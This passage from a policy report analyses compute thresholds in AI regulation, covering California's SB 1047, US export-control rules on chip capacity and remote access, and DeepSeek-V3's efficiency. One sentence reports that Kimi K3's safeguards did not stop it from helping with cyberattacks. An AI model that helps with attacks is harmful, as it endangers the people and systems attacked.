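SB 1047 would have imposed similar duties under state law, covering all customers rather than only foreign ones. As of June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill defined a computing cluster using the order's thresholds for networking speed and computing capacity (10^20 operations per second), but did not require the machines to be at a single site.

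An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator then had to:

- obtain the customer's basic identifying information and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses the customer used and the times of access
- hold these records for seven years and give them to the state on request
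- be able to shut down any machines in use for training a covered model

The analysis doesn't list when an operator had to use the shutdown capability on its own initiative. The bill did let the Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and an operator could have used the capability to comply. Operators also had to publish uniform prices, but could offer discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers.

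The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 as a whole, so their opposition is weak evidence of how much the cluster duties mattered to them.

None of the later state frontier laws kept these duties. One likely reason is that those laws focus on what developers must publish and report, and a cloud provider may have no model of its own. Another probable reason is that customers can avoid one state's checks by renting machines in another, so customer checks make more sense as a federal rule.

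### From operations per second to processing performance

Export controls regulate computing capacity through the sale of chips. They measure it in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both. The order's test did not specify a bit length, so an owner could get two different speeds for the same cluster.

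Some export rules apply total processing performance (TPP) limits to each chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), license review for sales to China depends on whether a chip's TPP is under 21,000 and on its memory bandwidth. A per-chip limit doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can acquire.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, counted the total instead. Published in January 2025, it required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, as well as the weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies, such as Japan and Germany, were largely exempt. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries had limits on quantity:

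- One buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s.
- One country could install 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027 through ordinary licences, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau could double this if the government gave security assurances.
- A data centre company that passed a security review had its own limit in each country. It rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s.

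The bureau set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit for the last quarter of 2025 was 1.58 billion TPP, almost exactly the combined performance of the 100,000 H100s in the order's cluster test. By the bureau's forecast, a cluster at the 2023 threshold would therefore be about a year behind the frontier by the end of 2025. This is a strong argument for a threshold that rises over time, at least if the aim is to find only the leading clusters.

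The diffusion rule also required buyers in allied countries who used the exemption to certify that they would not rent customers from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a controlled model.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce it. The decision followed protests from industry and US allies. Under an older requirement, exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

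### Remote access since November 2026

The older requirement covered the sale of chips but left Chinese companies free to rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

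According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The 12 million TPP can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

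Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the order's cluster threshold. At 40% utilization, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. In one year they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Twelve million TPP makes more sense as a limit on running models, which takes far fewer chips than training the largest ones. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions both training and running.

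The same text requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. This know-your-customer duty serves to enforce an export control and does not require a report on each training run. The text exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and gives data centres that already serve the affected companies 90 days to obtain a licence. It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

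The tests count different things, as the table shows. The last column converts each threshold into H100s.

| Test | Quantity it counts | Threshold | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Maximum speed of a linked cluster on one site | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | Maximum speed of a linked cluster, without sparsity | More than 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
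| SB 1047 | Maximum speed of a linked cluster | At least 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
| Diffusion rule, buyer limit | Capacity shipped to one buyer in a year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Diffusion rule, country limit | Capacity installed in one country | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Remote access rule, 2026 | Capacity provided to companies from listed countries | 12 million TPP | 760 |

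### Privacy, cost and divided work

Reports on hardware can expose trade secrets, since the size and location of a planned cluster reveal a company's strategy. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this information "extremely sensitive" when it proposed the 2024 rule. The Defense Production Act prohibits its publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Customers' privacy is a separate concern, because SB 1047 would have given the state access to seven years of their connection records. But those records would have covered only customers who rented enough computing power for a training run costing over $100 million, which few private individuals do. Identity checks on every foreign account are harder to defend on privacy grounds because they also affect small customers.

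The amount of compliance work depends on the same distinction. If the 2024 rule had covered all 15 companies in the bureau's highest estimate, each would have spent about 330 hours a year on it. Checking every foreign account would involve many more transactions, and tracing a customer's ultimate parent takes more work than recording a name and address.

The most serious objection is that companies can avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster predicted in 2023 that some would build clusters just below the order's threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below an export limit. The one-site condition made avoidance easier, since a company could link two sites of 60,000 H100s each and report neither. The 2024 draft and the 2026 rule both address this by counting linked sites together.

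Dividing work among unrelated providers is harder to detect, because each provider sees only its own share. The diffusion rule addressed the same problem in chip sales by counting a buyer's purchases from all exporters. The buyer had to certify its running total, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the bureau, which could compare the certificates. The 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, adds up capacity only across linked data centres. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because training requires the chips to communicate constantly, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each site.

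## California's SB 1047 (2024)

SB 1047 mainly concerned developers, and only a small part of it dealt with cloud operators' duties. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Executive Order 14110 only made developers report on their models. SB 1047 would also have made them take precautions and let the state attorney general hold them liable for harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

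The final text required developers to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down before they began training. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and they could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

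These duties applied only to a "covered model". BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amendments dated between March and August, and at least five of them changed which models were covered.

### How the definition changed

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model that was either trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" or that one could reasonably expect to perform similarly to such a model on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models, as determined by industry best practice and standard-setting organisations. It also covered a model that scored below the threshold on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer could not avoid the law by making its model do badly on one test.

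The amendments of 20 March replaced the capability clauses with a single one. Under it, a model was covered if its training used enough compute that one could expect it to match or exceed, on common benchmarks of general performance, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The version of 8 April, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), deleted "in 2024" from the compute test but kept it in the capability clause. A developer could have read the old compute test as exempting every model trained after 2024.

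The definition then stayed the same until the Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 removed the capability clause, which had been an alternative to the compute threshold, and required both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million.

| Version (2024) | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
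| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability | A derivative, however much fine-tuning |
| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or enough compute to match such a model on general benchmarks | No change |
| 8 April | As in March, but the compute test applies to any year | No change |
| 16 April, 30 April, 16 May | No change | No change |
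| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning exceeds 25% of the original compute |
| 20 June | No change until 2027, when a state office can alter the compute threshold | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| 3 July | No change | No change |
| 19 and 22 August | No change, but a different agency can alter the threshold | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost also exceeds $10 million |

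### Why the capability alternative went

The capability clause was an early attempt to write effective compute into law. It used 2024 methods as a fixed reference, so it would have covered more models as methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would match one trained with 10^26 in 2024, and the clause would have covered it.

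According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the clause would eventually cover smaller models, and that many models would soon exceed 10^26 operations anyway. Wiener made the June change to address both concerns.

Developers would also have had to predict how a model would perform, because some of their duties began before training, when a model has no benchmark scores. They would then have had to compare that prediction with the performance of a model that did not publicly exist. In 2027, for example, a developer would have had to estimate how such a model, built with three-year-old methods, would have scored on the tests then in common use.

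The bill also did not specify who would choose those tests. The February text referred to best practice and standard-setting organisations, but the March text removed that reference. A proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, had until July 2026 to issue guidance on which models were covered. Until then, a developer and the attorney general could each have picked "commonly used" benchmarks that supported their own view.

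The bill also exempted models from most of its requirements based on capability. Under the first text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant ruling out hazardous capabilities. One way to do so was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

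The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) had called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" earlier that month. In a later letter for a coalition of trade associations, it argued that developers could not determine whether a model qualified without training it, and could not train it without that determination. The first claim is right, but the second is wrong for the April text, which let a developer without an exemption train a model if it took the required precautions.

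In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that letter when it proposed abolishing the exemption. It added that a bill that treats models above a certain size as inherently risky should not fully exempt some of them. After the amendments of 20 June, a model's capability no longer affected whether the bill covered it, and remained only as something developers had a duty to assess.

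The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected to the loss of the capability clause, writing in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change "severely weakens" the bill. He was right that the clause was the only part of the definition that would have kept up with better methods. Legislators could have fixed its defects, for example by having the Division publish a list of benchmarks and qualifying scores each year. Developers could then have checked whether a model qualified, though only once it was far enough along in training to score.

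### Why cost came in

The bill's supporters used the $100 million figure before it appeared in the bill. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's sponsors, describes covered models as those above 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities", and adds that they would cost over $100 million to train. This was a fair estimate at 2024 prices for models above 10^26 operations, but it could not stay true for the others, because a model that matches an older one with less compute also costs less to train.

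The June amendment wrote the estimate into the bill, which assured start-ups and academics that they would not be covered as training became cheaper. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, also describes the cost criterion as designed to exclude small companies' models, though it mistakenly gives the compute threshold in operations per second. The Assembly committee used the cost figure to rebut what it called misconceptions, and stressed that only a new act of the legislature could change the figure.

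The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In letters that the committee quoted, the Action Fund wrote of "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", and Encode Justice repeated that covered models would cost at least $100 million. A coalition of laboratories, start-ups and others, including the Future Society, said that a model had to meet both criteria to be covered. Chapman University, student safety groups at Harvard and MIT, and the venture capital funds Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures also registered support.

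Trade associations still objected to the bill despite the cost criterion. In June, CalChamber's coalition acknowledged "important steps" towards meeting the concerns of open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for others to use and change. But it remained worried about research and start-ups, and objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, also opposed the bill. This suggests that exempting small developers did not address the objections of groups that disliked the liability or feared for companies that build on large models.

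Chamber of Progress made a different argument about competition. It wrote that the bill would discourage newcomers from training their own models, because models built on those of the largest companies escaped most of the duties. After 5 June, this argument applied only to newcomers that could spend more than $100 million on a single model. Few start-ups can spend that much, but those that can are the most likely rivals to the largest companies.

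### What 10^26 operations cost

The bill counted operations, but cloud companies sell time on chips, so a developer had to convert one into the other. An Nvidia H100 with a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour. The calculation for a model at the threshold is then:

10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

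70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

At $2 per chip-hour, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations met both criteria, because its 70 million chip-hours cost $140 million. Below about $1.42 per chip-hour, the same training cost less than the $100 million threshold, so the bill did not cover the model. At those prices, the cost criterion alone determined which models were large enough to be covered.

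| Price of an H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute needed to come into scope |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from $140 million to the bill's $100 million threshold in about a year if the computation that a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite. They estimate that such a run costs $70 million, which would have put it outside the bill from the start. At $1.80 per chip-hour, however, $70 million buys only 39 million chip-hours, so the chips would have to run at about 72% of their rated 16-bit speed, which few large training runs achieve.

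The result therefore depends heavily on how efficiently a developer uses its chips, and the bill did not specify what efficiency to assume. The break-even price is about $1.07 at 30% of the rated speed and about $1.78 at 50%. If two developers train identical models with slightly more than 10^26 operations when an H100 costs $1.60 an hour, the one that runs its chips at 40% has a cost of $112 million and is covered, while the one that runs them at 50% has a cost of $90 million and is exempt.

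The final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not use its own lower costs to stay below $100 million. Salaries and data did not count toward that threshold, and failed experiments counted only if a developer could treat them as part of the model's training.

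The bill also became clearer about when prices were to be measured. The text of 5 June referred to prices "at the time of training", which could change during a run of several months. From 20 June the bill used prices at the start of training, so a developer could estimate the cost beforehand and a later fall in prices could not take the model out of scope.

The June version also tied penalties to cost. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $140 million excluding labour, the maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million.

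### Who could change which number

The Assembly committee expected the compute threshold of 10^26 operations to become wrong eventually, but did not know whether it would be too high or too low. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that compute, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Better data and designs might make a later model trained with similar compute dangerous, and the threshold would then need to be lower. Or models at 10^26 might prove harmless, and testing them would waste regulators' time once models of 10^28 or 10^29 operations existed.

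The amendments of 20 June let the Frontier Model Division update the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. The August amendments gave this task to the existing Government Operations Agency and required approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to review the thresholds every year, considering scientific literature, international standards, federal thresholds, stakeholders' views and the compute behind any models officials identified as likely to cause critical harm. If it issued no regulation, the original thresholds stayed in force.

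Neither body could change the $100 million cost threshold. It would rise each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, even as the price of computing fell.

The agency could therefore have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it. Raising the compute figure to 10^27 would have removed models from the law, but lowering it to 10^25 would have added none, because a model would still have had to cost over $100 million to be covered. The committee recognized this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to act if cheap models at 10^26 turned out to be dangerous. The agency could not have covered those models itself, even with evidence of the danger, because small developers had been promised that no official could bring them into scope.

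### Fine-tuned models

The bill also had to assign responsibility for a covered model after someone else changed it. Until June, it treated any modified copy as a "derivative" and left most duties with the original developer, however much training another company had added. Open-source developers objected that they could not control what others did with published weights.

The 5 June version of the bill ended the original developer's responsibility once fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original compute. The 20 June version replaced this percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are similar for a model trained with 10^26 operations, since 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning before responsibility passed to the new developer, while the fixed threshold required only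 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute.

The committee doubted that the original developer could do what either approach required. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million used in the original training. A developer would have had to guarantee that its model would stay safe even after modifications far larger than this.

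In August, the bill added a cost criterion for fine-tuning, which now had to cost more than $10 million and use more than 3 × 10^25 operations to meet the bill's criteria. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, that much compute cost about $42 million, so the cost criterion had no effect at 2024 prices. It would have mattered if the agency had lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning below about 7 × 10^24 operations, the amount $10 million could buy, because reductions beyond that point would not have brought in more developers.

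The final definition of a derivative also left a gap. It included a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless they had also combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. The original developer still had to describe in its safety plan how it tested for the risks of later modifications.

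### The last round of lobbying

By August the main argument had moved from the definition to the regulator and the penalties. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division after stakeholders complained of too much institutional overhead. The amendments also removed explicit mention of model shutdown and deletion as court remedies. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* attributed changes in this round to the AI company Anthropic.

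OpenAI continued to oppose the bill. Two of its former employees wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that most of the requirements matched what the company claimed to do voluntarily, and OpenAI replied that the two had misrepresented its position. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress wrote that the bill would bring economic risks "with very little public safety benefit".

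The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate approved the amended text the next day.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he said the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks.

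He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

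Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and thought the bill lacked that basis.

Supporters said the veto left the public less protected than an imperfect law would have. Wiener said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", in a statement quoted in *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, a copy of a Verge report. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the decision a setback for responsible development worldwide. Teri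 Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, described the bill as the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). CalChamber thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

### How well the objections hold up

Newsom was right that the bill missed small models. A general-purpose model trained by distillation with 10^24 operations would have cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, one seventieth of the cost criterion. The bill also did not copy the executive order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data, so a specialist model for designing proteins could have been dangerous and still far too small for the bill to cover.

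However, the February text would have partly met this objection. Its capability clauses covered smaller models that matched the large ones in general ability, though not narrow biological models. Wiener removed those clauses after critics complained that they would cover smaller models, and less than four months later the governor vetoed the bill partly because it did not cover them. Satisfying both objections would have required a better way to identify dangerous small models, and neither the critics nor the governor, in his veto message, proposed one.

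The objection is also a better argument for adding a criterion than for having no law. The veto left developers of both large and small models without safety duties in California. A law limited to large models might well create false confidence, but the legislature could have stated plainly what the bill did not cover and dealt with specialist models separately.

The objection about use, which CalChamber had made in June, is weaker because SB 1047 concerned mass casualties and very large losses, harms that do not depend on the setting in which a customer uses a model. Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted the bill with Colorado's approach, which regulates AI by business sector or application. The strict standards Newsom described applied to the model's potential for critical harm, whatever its everyday functions. A developer of a harmless large model would still have had to pay for a safety plan,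 tests and audits, which is a real cost but small compared with $100 million of computing.

Newsom's call for adaptability was only partly fair to the bill, which required the agency to review the compute thresholds against new evidence every year. His veto message did not mention this requirement. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so the reviews could not have extended the bill to the small models that worried him.

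The supporters' reply also has limits. When Wiener said there were no binding restrictions, the federal reporting duty was still in force, though it was hardly a restriction. The veto also prevented little immediate protection, because no released model was known to meet the bill's joint test of compute and cost. Even the three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations in May 2026 might not all have cost $100 million at market prices. The bill would have mattered most for models still in training, which such counts leave out.

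After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a policy framework for frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of the successor bill Wiener introduced the following year.

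## DeepSeek-V3 and the case against fixed thresholds

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model whose weights anyone could download. Three months earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, partly because it did not cover smaller models. V3 scored about as well as leading American chat models, but its training compute was far below both the EU's 10^25 threshold and the US figure of 10^26.

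### What V3 took to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

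This sum covers only the official training run, not earlier research or DeepSeek's experiments with designs, methods and data. Because it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries and does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. These omissions matter to anyone who wants to know what it costs to build a company like DeepSeek, but they would have mattered much less under SB 1047, which measured cost in much the same way.

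By the usual formula, the training compute was:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US threshold. Its training cost was about an eighteenth of SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

The reported hours fit this result, since each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second during pre-training, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute, to make a separate estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours. It concluded that V3's design still followed those laws.

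### How V3 compared with other models of 2024

DeepSeek tested V3 against other companies' models. The table combines some of its results with compute estimates from Epoch AI. The V3 estimate is the one calculated above.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
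| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

The claim that V3 scored similarly to GPT-4o and Claude with a tenth of the compute is partly circular, because Epoch AI inferred those models' compute from their benchmark scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a better comparison because Epoch AI could calculate its compute from the number of parameters and tokens. V3 equalled or beat Llama on these tests with less than a tenth of the operations. However, Epoch AI thinks Llama 3 was probably less efficient than the other leading models, which would exaggerate V3's advantage.

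DeepSeek also chose the tests it reported for V3, so the scores may overstate the model's ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) later found that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, was about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests.

### The argument against a fixed number

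Critics had predicted a case like V3. Hooker had warned that small models were overtaking larger ones. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argued in 2024 that a compute threshold encourages developers to stay below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". However, nothing in V3's technical report suggests that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a legal threshold.

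The strength of the argument depends on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives an idea of that speed. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scores 142 and took about 4 × 10^24, roughly a fifth as many.

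How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If a given level of ability is dangerous in itself, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If the danger lies mainly in new abilities that nobody has studied, the law needs to cover whichever models are most advanced, and a model that only matches last year's abilities is less of a concern. The EU's moving standard for high-impact capabilities fits this second concern. V3 was close enough to the leading models in December 2024 that it arguably met that standard, which would make it a candidate for designation.

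### Where the savings came from

Better engineering explains much of V3's efficiency. The model uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If it had used all of them, training on the same data would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time instead of one, which improved its scores. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made training faster and cheaper but did not reduce the number of operations. Training with 8-bit numbers can therefore bring a model below a cost threshold, but not below a compute threshold.

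DeepSeek also improved V3 through distillation, fine-tuning it on reasoning examples from an internal model in its R1 series. To measure the effect, DeepSeek applied the same method to an older model, V2.5, whose score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on a set of programming problems. Distillation may therefore account for much of V3's 12-point lead over Claude on MATH-500, but it explains less of V3's performance in general knowledge.

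Counting the teacher's compute might not have brought V3 into scope. If the teacher had taken as much compute as V3, the total would have been 6.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators correct for the compute that distillation saves. Applying their full factor of 10 would put V3 at 3.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the US one. That correction is probably too large for V3, because DeepSeek used distillation only after pre-training. New York's RAISE Act later dealt with distillation in a separate clause.

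A model can also gain ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, and through more computation when it is used. R1 relied on both to work through problems at length. Their effects are hard to separate from those of distillation. After distillation, V2.5's average answer on MATH-500 grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so some of its improvement came from doing more computation per answer.

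*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that computation at the time of use "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. But it adds that many techniques reach a plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more computation per answer. The paper suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 might save the approach.

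*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead recommends that any measure of a model's ability include computation at the time of use. That would be difficult to put into law because a developer cannot know before release how much computation customers will use for an answer, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot find out afterward. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime still relies on training compute alone. The paper treats thresholds as useful for finding models that may be highly capable, but not for governing what happens after training.

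### Can the leaders use the same methods?

Defenders of thresholds reply that a company with a hundred times DeepSeek's computing power can adopt the same efficient methods and train a better model, so the most capable models should still be those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler had already described efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than a way of evading the law.

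Later evidence supports this for the field as a whole, since the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the delay vary:

- On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.
- *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones.
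- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

The longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks, because developers can tune a model to public tests. The lag is also longer for cyberattack skills, which matter more to legislators than general scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months.

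But compute is a poor guide to the ranking of individual models. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146.5 on Epoch AI's index after about 4.2 × 10^24 training operations. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released five months earlier, scores 147.4 after roughly 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as many. The Grok figure is speculative, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its larger pre-training run. Still, Heim and Koessler had doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model overtake others with orders of magnitude more compute, and V3.2 came very close to doing so.

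### Catching the first model

A threshold may not need to cover every capable model, as long as it covers the first one to reach a dangerous ability. Officials can then learn about the ability from its developer's tests and prepare before cheaper models acquire it. They would have roughly three to ten months on the estimates above, which is enough time to fix some software flaws but hardly enough to pass a law.

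The delay matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The British and US institutes tested one such model, Kimi K3, and found it well below the newest leading models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The article suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

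This defence also assumes that the first model will be above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though this figure is also speculative. If it is right, GPT-5 was above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the US threshold of 10^26, so the defence is stronger for the EU threshold.

### Revising the number

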